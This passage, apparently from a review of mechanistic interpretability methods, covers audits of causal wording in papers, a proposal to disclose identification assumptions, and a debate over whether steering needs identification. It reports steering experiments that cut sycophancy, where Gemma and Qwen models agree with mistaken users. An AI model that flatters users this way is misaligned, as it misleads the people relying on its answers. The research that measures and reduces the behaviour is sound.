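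In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once by what the method can establish and once by what the wording implies. For roughly half the claims, the wording could be read as stronger than the method allows. That figure depends on how they ranked verbs. For instance, they treat "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe works. The audit therefore shows that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, as Joshi and colleagues also interpret it, but not that half the findings are wrong.

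Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule instead, modeled on econometrics. A paper would have to:

1. state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, or say what evidence would count against it;
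5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Claims based on activation patching typically assume that the chosen components include every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behavior of interest. Stating these assumptions would change how Pandey's 70B results look, because 13% recovery is direct evidence against the first.

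Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder read ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a set of components reproduces the model's behavior, as support for a causal claim, and three more partly did so. In the second, two coders assessed 30 papers and again found none with such a section.

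The second audit is much weaker evidence than the first, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would hardly ever reveal a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, but it could equally mean that their categories were unclear. They acknowledge that neither audit measures how common the problem is. Their proposal is useful however common it is, since readers can evaluate a causal claim more easily when they know what it assumes. The main risk is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs, which Lin and Liu hope reviewers would catch.

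The Mechanistic Validity project uses tiered verdicts, which suit mixed evidence better than a single pass or fail. Under this system, the patching effect in Pandey's Llama models could count as established while the claim that the patched heads are necessary remains unproven.

### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would mean progress toward a practical goal, and judge methods by behavior on those tasks. If subtracting a direction reliably stops a model from agreeing with mistaken users and does no other harm, an engineer can use it without proving that the direction is unique or that the model normally relies on it.

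Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail in real use. Identification specifies which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false. For example, if the steering data contained only mistaken users, the assumption to check is that the direction has the same effect when a user is right.

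The studies in this section offer evidence for both sides. Genadi and colleagues chose their steering settings on one set of questions and then tried them on two others. In Gemma, sycophancy fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on one set but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the other, and nothing in the original result predicted the difference. Kelkar and colleagues found that their Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added and in Qwen when subtracted, so the sign that worked in one model did not carry over to the other. But ordinary behavioral tests revealed both problems quickly, without any theory of identification.

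Identification also doesn't guarantee that control will carry over to new settings, because its assumptions can fail there. How much identification is needed depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires isolating the individual variable. An engineer who wants a model to agree less, and who can retest every new model and kind of prompt, may be able to use any of several vectors. The case for identification is strongest when the model will face conversations that nobody can test in advance.
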